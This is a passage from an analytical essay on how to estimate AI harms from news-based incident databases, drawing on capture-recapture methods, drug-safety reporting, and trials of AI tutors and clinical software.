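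Investment scams seem to fit the stable-bias argument better. AIID entries rose from 13 in 2024 to 21 in 2025, a factor of 1.6, and investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, a factor of 1.5. This similar growth would fit a steady reporting probability. But the complaints cover all investment fraud, because the FBI did not publish a separate figure for AI until its 2025 report. Scammers probably used AI more in 2025. If so, complaints about AI scams rose by a factor of more than 1.5, and the database may have recorded a smaller share of these scams than in 2024.

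The probability that the press reports a self-driving car crash may well have fallen as the cars became familiar. Researchers could check this by sampling each year's federal crash filings and searching the news for every crash in the sample. This would give them a yearly reporting probability for crashes of a given severity, which they could use to correct the press count. It would not help much with chatbots or credit scores, whose coverage has risen and fallen at different times.

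### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Epidemiologists often have incomplete lists of cases, and they can use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many cases appear on none of them. The name comes from biologists who catch, mark and release some fish, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked. Researchers have also used the method to estimate deaths in war. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies a modern version to Gaza.

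The simplest version uses two lists:

*estimated total = cases on list 1 × cases on list 2 ÷ cases on both*

Suppose one list has 120 cases and the other has 80, with 40 on both. Half the cases on the second list also appear on the first, so the first list presumably contains half of all cases, and the total is 120 × 80 ÷ 40 = 240. The two lists together contain 160 different cases, which leaves 80 on neither list.

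The calculation requires that no cases join or leave the population while the lists are compiled, and that researchers can tell exactly which entries on the two lists are the same case. Every case must have the same chance of inclusion on at least one of the lists, and being on one list must not make a case more or less likely to be on the other. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) points out that researchers can't verify this last condition from the data, because they don't know how many cases are missing from both lists.

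The AIID and the AIM draw on much of the same news, so a single article can lead a volunteer to submit a case to the AIID and also bring it into the AIM. This inflates the overlap between the two. Because the estimate is calculated by dividing by the overlap, the estimated total is then too small.

Removing shared articles would not solve the problem. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) explains that two lists become dependent whenever some cases are easier to catch than others, even if the lists are unconnected. Harms differ in this way because some are more newsworthy than others. In the invented example below, two databases work separately, but both are much more likely to catch newsworthy harms.

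| | Newsworthy harms | Obscure harms | All harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Chance of entering each database | 80% | 2% | |
| Expected cases in each database | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| Expected cases in both | 64 | 0.36 | 64.36 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 900 | **149** |

Applying the formula to all the cases together gives 98 × 98 ÷ 64.36, or about 149, when the real number is 1,000. The estimate is too low because the databases contain nearly all the newsworthy harms but few of the others, so they overlap heavily and appear almost complete.

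Statisticians usually deal with this by dividing the cases into similar groups and estimating each group separately. This works perfectly in the table only because the table uses expected values. In practice, the number of obscure harms that appear in both databases would be a whole number, most often zero, and when it was zero the formula would divide by zero. Someone would also have to know which harms were obscure.

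The self-harm cases show how misleading the result could be. For 2025, the AIID had six individual cases and the cleaned AIM data had three. Mengesha and colleagues don't give the overlap, but if all three were among the six, the estimate would be 6 × 3 ÷ 3 = 6, which would imply that the press had found every case in the country.

Data errors can instead make the estimate too high. If software fails to recognise that two entries describe the same event, it undercounts the overlap, which inflates the estimated total. Duplicates within the AIM have a similar effect. These errors might partly offset the bias from shared news, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel it out.

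A third list helps somewhat because it lets researchers model some of the dependence between pairs of lists. They still have to assume that no dependence involves all three lists together, and three databases built from news would very likely violate that assumption.

A news database would be better paired with a list that doesn't depend on newsworthiness, such as hospital records, though even then the two lists might not be independent. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) notes that positive dependence is common in health surveillance, but that some pairs, such as hospital and police records of injured children, can show negative dependence. An AI company's file of settled complaints and news coverage might also be negatively dependent, because a confidential settlement adds a case to the file while keeping it out of the news.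 The overlap would then be too small, and the estimate would exaggerate the number of missing cases.

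## What drug safety learned from voluntary reports

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete lists of harms for over sixty years. In 1961 William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote to the *Lancet* about babies born with missing or severely shortened limbs after their mothers took thalidomide, a sedative, during pregnancy. He asked whether other doctors had seen the same thing. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori et al., 2024) traces modern drug-safety monitoring back to that letter.

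Many countries now ask McBride's question permanently through spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, patients and firms send in suspected side effects as they notice them. These reports pass through much the same filters as AI incidents. Researchers have measured the resulting biases far more thoroughly for drugs than for AI, and have worked out which ones a simple calculation can remove.

A suspected side effect usually goes through six steps:

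1. **Suspicion.** A doctor, pharmacist or patient connects a symptom with a drug.
2. **Report.** That person fills in a form and sends it to a national centre or to the manufacturer. The German form requires only a few details, such as the patient's date of birth and sex, the reaction and the suspected drug. Other drugs and medical history are optional.
3. **Coding.** Staff translate the description into a standard medical vocabulary, so that "my muscles hurt" and "aching all over" can both become "myalgia". They also look for duplicates.
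4. **Causality assessment.** An assessor asks whether the symptom began after the patient took the drug, whether it went away when the patient stopped, and whether something else could explain it.
5. **Signal detection.** Software looks for pairs of drug and reaction that turn up more often than expected. Reviewers check whether the reaction is already in the official product information and read the individual cases.
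6. **Follow-up study.** Researchers compare people who took the drug with people who didn't, using medical records or a trial.

In large databases the software often runs first, and assessors read only the cases behind its results. Either way, the first five steps produce at most a signal, and only the sixth measures the risk. A signal is a pattern that justifies investigation but doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm.

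### How many cases go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the side effects went unreported. Serious reactions were reported only somewhat more often, with a median under-reporting rate of 85% across 19 studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug.

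The spread between the studies matters as much as the median. In the middle half of the studies, under-reporting ranged from 82% to 98%, so between 2% and 18% of cases were reported. Correcting a count for under-reporting would mean multiplying it by about 6 at one end of that range and by 50 at the other.

Even a drug reaction too severe for a doctor to overlook can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening condition, usually caused by a drug, in which large areas of skin come away. *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions* (Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues, 2004) found that Canada's monitoring programme received 25 reports of it from 1995 to 2000. Hospital records for the same years contained 4,349 admissions under a diagnostic code that also covers other skin conditions. The researchers estimated that 674 of these were toxic epidermal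 necrolysis, which gives a reporting rate of about 4%. Counting only the 250 cases treated at burn centres gives a rate of 10%, which is probably too high because only 14 of the 22 centres contributed cases and some patients must have been treated elsewhere.

Reporting rates depend heavily on local habits. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites one Australian hospital where staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. Those reports don't show that the hospital's patients were in more danger than Canada's, but readers of AI incident counts make a similar inference when they compare countries.

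Some of doctors' reasons for not reporting are mundane. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies, most of them surveys. Ignorance, such as not knowing how to report or believing that only serious reactions need reporting, came up in 86% of the studies, and lack of time or interest in 85%. On average, about a third of respondents gave each of these reasons.

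Doctors are also less likely to report a reaction that is already familiar, much as editors are less likely to run a familiar story, even though doctors don't need to attract readers. In research that Aung and colleagues cite, doctors were most likely to report a serious, unknown reaction to a new drug (81.1%), and a common reason for not reporting was that the reaction was already well known (75.6%).

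A German study gives some idea of how these preferences change the mix of cases. In *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions*, Graeff, Wehler and colleagues (2025) compared 2,022 voluntary reports sent to the German Medical Association's drug commission in 2017 with 2,215 cases that trained staff had identified in four hospitals' emergency departments.

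| | Voluntary reports | Emergency departments |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 61 | 73 |
| Patients aged 80 or over | 10.8% | 27.3% |
| Non-serious reactions | almost 50% | 12% |
| Most suspected drug group | Cholesterol drugs (21.2%) | Blood thinners (19.1%) |

New drugs and drugs in the news were prominent among the voluntary reports. Cholesterol drugs stood out, including two that had recently come onto the market, and so did hormonal contraceptives, after the media had discussed their possible psychiatric effects. Cortisone-type drugs and drugs that act on the brain, which cause many problems in older patients, stood out only in the hospitals.

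Publicity can't explain the whole difference, because the two sources cover different patients and neither covers all of them. Someone whose muscles ache after taking a cholesterol drug is unlikely to go to an emergency department, so the hospital data miss many of those cases.

### Reports that follow publicity

Drug-safety researchers have several names for changes in reporting that don't reflect changes in harm. Stimulated reporting is the general term for a rise that follows publicity or an official warning. When the rise is in reports linking one product to one effect, they call it notoriety bias. The Weber effect, named after a researcher who described it in 1984, is a peak in reports around the second year after a drug's launch, followed by a decline even if people keep using the drug.

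New Zealand provided an unusually clear case. In 2017 the government's drug-buying agency switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Two news outlets published three articles about patients who said it was harming them, in February and April 2018, and the country's most-watched television news programme broadcast four items between September and November. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, followed the reports that reached the national monitoring centre:

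| Period | Reports a month |
|---|---|
| Five months before any coverage | 6.00 |
| After the print stories | 25.50 |
| During the television coverage | 79.25 |

Reports fell back to about their earlier level after each wave. Their content changed too. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items had mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month before any coverage to 24 a month. But reports of some effects the items hadn't mentioned also increased, such as dizziness, which rose from 0.2 a month to 7.

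MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to, or blame a drug for symptoms they would have had anyway. That is plausible, since the drug didn't change between August and September. But patients who had felt ill for months may instead have learned from television that other people had the same problem and that they could report it. The monthly counts fit both explanations, but only under the first did the coverage help to cause real suffering, rather than prompt reports of suffering that was already there.

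A programme's reach also changes who reports. Graeff and colleagues cite research on hormonal contraceptives in which media coverage raised patients' share of reports from 23.5% to 98.6%. Anxiety and depression featured in 10.6% of the patients' reports before the coverage and 38.8% afterwards.

Some researchers think that notoriety matters less than these episodes suggest. Cutroneo and colleagues note that recent studies have downgraded its importance for signal detection, and cite *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014). That study compared the number of reports before and after US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) safety alerts for 100 drugs. For 43 of the drugs, the researchers could also make the same comparison around a sham alert, dated five quarters before the real one. Reports rose by at least 50% over the following half-year for 7 of the 43 drugs after the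 real alerts, and for 7 after the sham ones. The results were similar for the specific effect named in each alert, with reports rising that much in 10 of 61 cases after real alerts and 14 of 61 after sham ones.

This is good evidence that an average FDA alert doesn't flood the database, but weaker evidence about publicity in general. The comparison leaves out the quarter in which the FDA issued the alert, so it would miss much of a short spike like New Zealand's. The sham alerts also fall earlier in each drug's life, when growing sales would tend to push reports up, and this could hide a moderate effect of the real alerts. Most of the researchers worked for AdverseEvents, a company whose platform analysed these same reports. The supplement by Hoffman and colleagues does list exceptions, with sharp rises for some heart and blood-vessel problems, for suicidality, and for anger and hostility.

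More importantly for AI, the study tested official alerts, many of which the press probably ignored, so its findings offer little reassurance about databases built from news reports.

### What the odds ratio can remove

Since a raw count can't separate harm from publicity, drug-safety researchers compare proportions within the reports. One of the most common measures, the reporting odds ratio, requires only four numbers. The example below uses invented reports about a chatbot.

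| | Self-harm | All other harms |
|---|---|---|
| This product | a = 40 | b = 160 |
| All other products | c = 60 | d = 1,740 |

Among the reports on this product, there is one about self-harm for every four about something else, so the odds are 40 ÷ 160 = 0.25. For all the other products together, the odds are 60 ÷ 1,740, or about 0.034. The reporting odds ratio divides the first by the second:

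*reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = 7.25*

Self-harm is thus heavily over-represented among this product's reports. Under a common rule, a pair counts as a statistical signal if it has at least three reports and the lower bound of its 95% confidence interval is above 1. Here the interval is 4.7 to 11.2, so the pair passes easily.

Suppose a newspaper series about self-harm and this chatbot doubles the 40 reports and leaves the other three numbers unchanged. The ratio doubles to 14.5, though no additional harm has occurred. The new confidence interval, 10.0 to 21.0, excludes the old ratio. The interval allows for chance variation in the number of reports, but not for the effect of publicity on reporting.

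Other kinds of publicity have no effect on the ratio:

| What the publicity is about | a | b | c | d | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No publicity | 40 | 160 | 60 | 1,740 | 7.25 |
| The product, for any harm | 80 | 320 | 60 | 1,740 | 7.25 |
| Self-harm, with any product | 80 | 160 | 120 | 1,740 | 7.25 |
| Self-harm with this product | 80 | 160 | 60 | 1,740 | **14.5** |

A little algebra shows that this holds for any numbers. Let A, B, C and D be the true numbers of cases in the four cells, and split the reporting probability into four factors:

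- *r* is the general willingness to report, which affects all four cells.
- *p* is extra attention to the product, which affects *a* and *b*.
- *e* is extra attention to the effect, which affects *a* and *c*.
- *q* is extra attention to this effect with this product, which affects only *a*.

The reports are then *a = r·p·e·q·A*, *b = r·p·B*, *c = r·e·C* and *d = r·D*. In *a ÷ b*, the factors *r* and *p* cancel, and in *c ÷ d*, *r* cancels. Dividing one by the other removes *e*:

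*(a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = q × (A ÷ B) ÷ (C ÷ D)*

Only *q* remains. Van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002) derived this result for drugs in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*. They spread the pair's factor over all four cells, so it appears in their formula to the fourth power, but the conclusion is the same. Their example of a pair-specific bias is hair loss. Doctors rarely report it after chemotherapy, where everyone expects and accepts it, but they report it fairly often after terbinafine, a drug for fungal infections that many people take to improve the look of their nails.

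A Dutch television programme allowed researchers to check the theory. In March 2007 the consumer programme Radar questioned the safety of statins, a common type of cholesterol drug, and about two million people watched. Van Hunsel, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2009), in *Media attention and the influence on the reporting odds ratio*, found that the national centre received 251 reports about statins from patients in the next four months, compared with 30 in the previous four. Yet the odds ratios for individual statins and side effects before the broadcast had a correlation of 0.83 with those after it. Patients had reported more of nearly everything, so most of the publicity's effect acted like *p* and cancelled out of the odds ratios. The exceptions were muscle pain and joint pain, which made up a larger share of the statin reports than before.

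The result supports the algebra, but less firmly than the correlation suggests. If every odds ratio had doubled after the broadcast, the correlation would still have been perfect. Several other effects that the programme mentioned also rose as a share of patients' statin reports, but the numbers were too small for the increases to be statistically significant. For example, memory problems rose from 2.6% to 6.4% of these reports, and depression from 5.2% to 8.8%.

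The venlafaxine coverage seems to have worked more like *q*. Total reports rose about thirteenfold from the months before any coverage to the television period, while reports of suicidal thoughts rose sixtyfold. If reporting on other drugs stayed the same, the odds ratio for venlafaxine and suicidal thoughts would have risen about sixfold. This figure is rough because there were only two reports of suicidal thoughts before the coverage, and a single report may have counted more than once.

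Press coverage of chatbots is more like television coverage of suicidal patients than like a programme about the general safety of statins. An odds ratio calculated from an incident database could remove much of the bias towards famous companies and towards harms that are in fashion, but not the effect of a running story about one company's chatbot and suicide, which is the sort of story that newspapers follow for months.

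Publicity about a rival can also distort the ratio. If it doubled only the 60 self-harm reports on other products, this product's ratio would halve to about 3.6, and the product would seem safer. The ratio also cancels out product-wide danger, just as it cancels out product-wide publicity. A chatbot that caused twice as much harm of every kind would have twice the reports in both *a* and *b*, and its ratio would stay at 7.25. The ratio can therefore show that a product's harms have an unusual profile, but not that the product is more dangerous than another.

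A high ratio also doesn't show that the product caused the harm. Van der Heijden and colleagues calculate a ratio of 1.58 for heart failure and diuretics, drugs that make the body lose water. They don't find this surprising, because doctors prescribe diuretics for heart failure. A companion chatbot that attracts lonely and depressed people could also have a high ratio for self-harm even if it didn't harm its users.

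### Thalidomide and rofecoxib

Voluntary reports work best for harms that are rare and distinctive. Phocomelia is so rare that a doctor who saw two or three cases would look for a common cause. Reyes, Kortepeter and Muñoz say that reports have been particularly vital for detecting serious skin reactions to drugs, which are also rare and hard to mistake for ordinary illness. Even severe under-reporting of such harms may matter little, because a handful of reports is enough to start an investigation.

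Voluntary reports are much less likely to reveal that a drug causes a common illness than that it causes a rare one. Suppose 100,000 people take a drug for a year. If it causes ten cases of a condition that would otherwise affect one person in a million, those ten will stand out. If it raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.3%, it causes 300 extra heart attacks. But a doctor with fifty patients on the drug would see a heart attack about once every eighteen months instead of once every two years, and would have no reason to blame the drug for any of them.

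Regulators approved rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx and often taken for arthritis, in 1999, and over 80 million people used it. A trial submitted to the FDA in June 2000 found heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. The initial interpretation was that naproxen protected the heart. Warnings were added to rofecoxib's label in 2002, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in September 2004 after another trial confirmed the danger.

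In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) reconstructed when voluntary reports and health records could each have revealed a possible drug safety problem. The reports came from VigiBase, the World Health Organization's collection from over 100 countries, and the health records came from a network covering about 30 million Europeans.

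| | Health records | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|
| First heart attack on record with rofecoxib | Third quarter of 2000 | Fourth quarter of 2003 |
| Alarm threshold crossed | 2000 | Fourth quarter of 2004 |

The voluntary reports therefore crossed the alarm threshold just after the drug had left the market. Patadia and colleagues used a cautious estimate of how many times more often than expected a drug and a reaction are reported together, with an alarm threshold of 2. For this drug and heart attacks, the estimate was 2.9 in late 2004 and passed 48 in 2006, long after patients had stopped taking the drug. Of the 2,422 heart attacks in the reports, 93% had happened before the withdrawal but entered the database after the publicity. Patadia and colleagues suspect that lawsuits encouraged some of the late reports.

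These dates make rofecoxib better evidence of stimulated reporting than venlafaxine, because the news can't have caused the heart attacks. They also show that stimulated reports can be accurate. The patients had suffered heart attacks, and the drug probably caused some of them. The publicity raised the probability of reporting from close to zero, but too late to protect anyone.

The health records had no such delay, because hospitals record heart attacks whatever they think the cause is. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using British family doctors' records. It covered 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. Comparing each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with their use in earlier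 periods would have detected the harm two years after the launch. Comparing these patients with similar users who had no such event would have taken three years.

Over the full period, the first analysis gives an increase in risk of 83% and the second only 18%. Part of the gap may come from the drug's growing popularity, which made patients more likely to be taking it in any later period, ill or not. In both studies, the researchers also knew which drug and which illness to look for. A system that searched all drugs and all illnesses in 2000 would have produced other alarms too, some of them false, and someone would have had to decide which to pursue.

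Some AI harms are easy to recognise, as thalidomide's were. Legal briefs that cited non-existent court cases were so odd that the first examples revealed the problem. Other harms are harder to recognise, as rofecoxib's were. Depression in a heavy chatbot user, or a refused loan, has so many possible causes that the person affected may never suspect the software. *Reported drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for malignant neoplasm progression in FAERS* (2026) describes the same difficulty with cancer drugs, where doctors tend to attribute a growing tumour to the disease or a failed treatment rather than report it as a side effect.

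### How far the comparison with journalism goes

Voluntary drug reports and news reports both favour what is new and serious, and neither covers people who used a product unharmed. Voluntary drug reporting typically misses over 90% of cases, even though it is run largely by health professionals and has a standard form and official encouragement. Newspapers lack these advantages, so they probably catch no larger a share of AI harms, except perhaps the most dramatic ones.

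In other respects drug reporting has advantages that journalism lacks, though some of them are smaller than they look.

People who report drug side effects often have medical training. A doctor can usually tell a rash from a dangerous skin reaction and can check what else the patient was taking. But patients also file reports, and *Influence of differential source patterns in the detection of signals* (2024) lists lawyers as another source. A journalist may spend months on a single case and obtain documents that no doctor would ask for.

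Drug reports are coded, so two doctors in different countries who describe the same reaction in different words produce the same entry, and researchers can fill in the four cells of an odds ratio. Editors of incident databases have to extract the equivalent information from articles written for other purposes, which may not name the model or explain how people were using it. Drug safety researchers also have far more reports. By 2014 the FDA's database was receiving almost a million a year, according to Hoffman and colleagues, several hundred times the AI Incident Database's total in spring 2026. Those AI incidents are spread over hundreds of products and dozens of harms, so most combinations of product and harm would have one incident or none.

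Drug regulators can estimate exposure from sales and prescription figures. AI companies publish some user numbers, but rarely the number of people who use a system for a particular purpose, such as advice about suicidal thoughts. Exposure figures alone aren't enough to calculate a harm rate. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that comparing two drugs' risks would also require knowing precisely how much under-reporting there is for each, which researchers seldom do.

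In the European Union, a company that sells a drug must by law run its own monitoring system, and all suspected side effects that doctors, patients and companies report go into one central database. German doctors also have a professional duty to report, though Graeff and colleagues cite a survey in which only 43% of general practitioners knew about it. Newspapers have no duty to report any particular harm, and reporting laws for AI are still narrow. A duty to report can also produce too many reports. In *When More Is Less*, Klein, Scholl and colleagues studied "precautionary reports", which lack a causal link with the drug and can pile up through companies' patient support programmes.

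The largest difference between drug safety reporting and journalism is that repeated cases are more valuable in drug safety. Doctors lose interest in familiar reactions, much as editors do in familiar stories, but analysts need at least three cases to apply the usual statistical test, and more to find out whether the danger depends on the dose, the patient's age or another drug.

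## Harms that build up slowly

Every reporting system, whether a newspaper or a drug regulator runs it, depends on somebody connecting one person's injury, on a certain date, with a product. People harmed by the painkiller rofecoxib had heart attacks, which hospitals record. But a student who reasons a little worse after two years of relying on a chatbot has no date of injury, may not know that anything has happened, and can't find out how well they would have reasoned without the chatbot.

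Better journalism would only partly fix this, because other channels also depend on single events. A regulator's incident form has a field for the date of the event, and a lawsuit needs a claimant who can show that the defendant probably caused the loss.

### Slow violence

*Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (Nixon, 2011) gave this kind of harm its best-known name. It defines slow violence as violence that "occurs gradually and out of sight", with delayed destruction spread over time and space. Most of the book's examples are environmental. One is US nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands. The last of the sixty-seven tests was in 1958, but well into the 1980s women there were still giving birth to severely malformed babies who lived for only a few hours.

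Nixon argues that people usually consider violence newsworthy because it is "event focused, time bound, and body bound". The casualties of slow violence typically go uncounted, and the memory of the cause has often faded by the time the effects appear. Politicians have little reason to prevent these harms, since the benefits may arrive decades after they leave office. Nixon wants writers to turn such harms into stories that move people, as Rachel Carson did for the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962).

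Stories can draw attention to a slow harm, but they can't show how many people it affects. When Rachel Carson wrote about DDT, she could also draw on chemistry, because DDT leaves residues that a laboratory can measure. Reporters covering dependence on chatbots have no residue to measure.

Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights*, applies the idea of slow violence to AI. Human rights law is meant to let individuals hold powerful bodies to account, but Teo argues that people are increasingly unable to understand the harms AI systems do to them or to find anyone answerable. Teo also argues that AI weakens the reasons for particular rights, such as privacy and freedom of thought, and strains the broader idea of human dignity. These arguments are conceptual. Researchers could test the claim about individuals, for instance by asking people a bank had turned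 down whether they knew a model was involved, but nobody could log the weakening of the case for privacy as an incident.

Researchers who work with incident databases acknowledge the problem in their own data. Mengesha and colleagues, citing Nixon and Teo, warn that news-based databases under-represent chronic and diffuse harms. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the severity scale for its incident tracker, rates one incident at a time and so leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as worker displacement.

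In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and the AIAAIC also requires it to be sudden. Li and colleagues therefore think that harms that accumulate without a trigger are unlikely to appear in either database.

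This gap may have affected Li and colleagues' main result. In most of the 499 incidents, the people harmed had not used the AI system themselves. Many were the subjects of deepfakes. But Li and colleagues point out that some cumulative harms, including weaker critical thinking, addiction and isolation, may fall largely on users. Someone who took the counts at face value would conclude that generative AI is fairly safe for its users, but the databases were very unlikely to capture these cumulative harms.

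A diffuse harm can still produce an incident if it forces an institution to act. For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-written submissions that they closed their online submission portals. The extra submissions had already taken hours to read, but reporters had no event to write about until the portals closed.

### Harm to workers in two incident trackers

The press writes a lot about AI and jobs, so harms to workers are a useful test of how well incident databases record what the press covers. For *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) and the AI Incident Database (AIID) on 1 August 2024.

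The AIM listed workers as affected in 600 US incidents since January 2023, drawn from 6,744 news reports. It marked 35% of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25% in the whole database. In arts and entertainment, the share was 70%. Much of what looked like a record of harm to workers was therefore a record of predictions. (The OECD changed its detection method three months later, so the shares may be different now.)

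The AIID had no direct way to filter for incidents involving workers, so Ledford searched its 3,545 news reports for terms such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace", then read the results and judged which incidents involved AI harming or endangering people through their work. Only 57 of the 721 incidents (8%) did. The search terms were also unreliable. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were about labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were, because many of the others concerned settlements with consumers or the internal affairs of AI companies.

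The 57 incidents included warehouse injuries, biased hiring tools and dismissals based on software. Such harms can be tied to a workplace and usually to a date. A translator whose clients each send slightly less work every year would probably not appear in either database.

Reporters also wrote at length about the Hollywood strikes, but Ledford notes that such attention has little to do with how exposed an industry's workers are. Ledford concludes that the two trackers don't represent labour harms well enough to support comprehensive policy. That seems right, but the study had no independent count of harm to workers, so it can't show how many cases the trackers missed.

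### Fifty thousand cases that nobody can identify

Suppose 10% of people have a spell of depression in a given year, and using some AI product raises that to 10.5%. Among 10 million users, the product would cause 50,000 extra cases that year, bringing the total from 1,000,000 to 1,050,000.

Of the 1,050,000 people who used the product and became depressed, about 50,000, or one in 21, would not have become depressed without it, but nobody can tell which ones. In a civil lawsuit, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and a probability of about 5% falls far short. A reporter who looked into any single case might well find a divorce or a lost job that explained it better.

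The extra cases become visible only when researchers compare large groups. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people they need:

*people in each group = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ difference²*

Here *p* is the usual rate, 0.10, and the difference is 0.005, so the answer is 16 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.000025 = 57,600. With that many people in each group, one would expect 5,760 cases without the product and 6,048 with it. The gap of 288 is about 2.8 times its standard error, which measures how much such a gap typically varies by chance. A study of this size would find a statistically significant difference about four times out of five. (The 16 in the rule is twice the square of 2.8, rounded up.)

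The number of people needed rises steeply as the effect gets smaller:

| Rate with the product | Extra cases among 10 million users | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 500,000 | about 600 |
| 11% | 100,000 | about 14,000 |
| 10.5% | 50,000 | about 58,000 |
| 10.1% | 10,000 | about 1.4 million |

ProPublica could expose the disparity in COMPAS scores with records on about 7,000 people because the gap between Black and white defendants was over 20 percentage points. A newsroom would struggle to find a gap of half a point, even if it affected far more people.

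The rule also assumes that everyone in one group uses the product and nobody in the other does. If only 15% of the first group used it, the difference between the groups would shrink to 0.075 percentage points, and the study would need about 2.6 million people in each.

### A trial of an AI tutor

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in the autumn of 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose half of them to offer students a chatbot that answered questions from the course materials. Because the choice was random, the groups with and without the chatbot differed at the start only by chance.

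The results came out in October 2026. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes, by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students.

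An individual student could not have reported this harm, because a slightly lower grade has many possible causes. It is also unclear whether the tutor caused the harm. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that only about 15% of students with access used the tutor. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) reports that about 40% of those users had just one session.

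If the tutor lowered only its users' grades, and 15% of students used it in the same-course sections too, each user's grade would have had to fall by 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations. That would move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. Bartanen, an education professor, finds it hard to believe that a tool so few students used had such a large effect.

Other things could have caused the effect. Students had access to other AI tools, and some may have taken an official tutor as permission to rely on them. Instructors may also have changed how they taught. The grades don't show which explanation is right. Chance is also a bigger problem than the number of students suggests, because the researchers randomised only 30 instructors, and one instructor's habits affect a whole class. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and one of the paper's authors, told Palmer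 that the study had no clear findings. The university has held off on a wider release.

Other trials found gains. *One Click Away* (2026) describes a two-year experiment in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where an AI tutor that coached pupils instead of giving answers raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), the gain was 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. At Maryland, only two instructors ended the term with the chatbot set to guide students towards an answer, and nearly three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions. If the harm there was real, it may well have come from how the university set up the tutor and how students used it rather than from AI tutoring in general.

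Trials are also short. A semester can't reveal the effects of ten years of dependence, and researchers could not ethically assign teenagers to that.

### Doctors who lose practice

Researchers can study longer or riskier exposure by following people who start using AI for reasons unrelated to the study. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues did this in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, using data from four Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

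The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction of AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. By the rule of thumb, a reliable test for a fall of that size needs about 900 patients in each group, so the study was somewhat small.

If the doctors had really lost skill, they missed growths in about 39 of the 648 patients. Some of those patients could develop cancer years later, though most probably would not. Neither those who did nor a reporter would have reason to blame an AI system that nobody had used in the examination.

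The study had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced the software, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. It also can't show whether the loss of skill would worsen over several years or pass.

People who choose whether to use AI are even harder to compare. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 Arizona middle-school pupils who could use an AI maths tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, but they may simply have been more motivated. The same problem could exaggerate the harm in a study of companion chatbots, which may attract lonely people.

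### Identical applicants with different names

Discrimination by software is easier to isolate because an auditor can submit the same application twice and change only the applicant's name. Any consistent difference in the results must come from the name. Nobody can make this comparison for a depressed user or a student, because nobody can observe how that person would have fared without the software.

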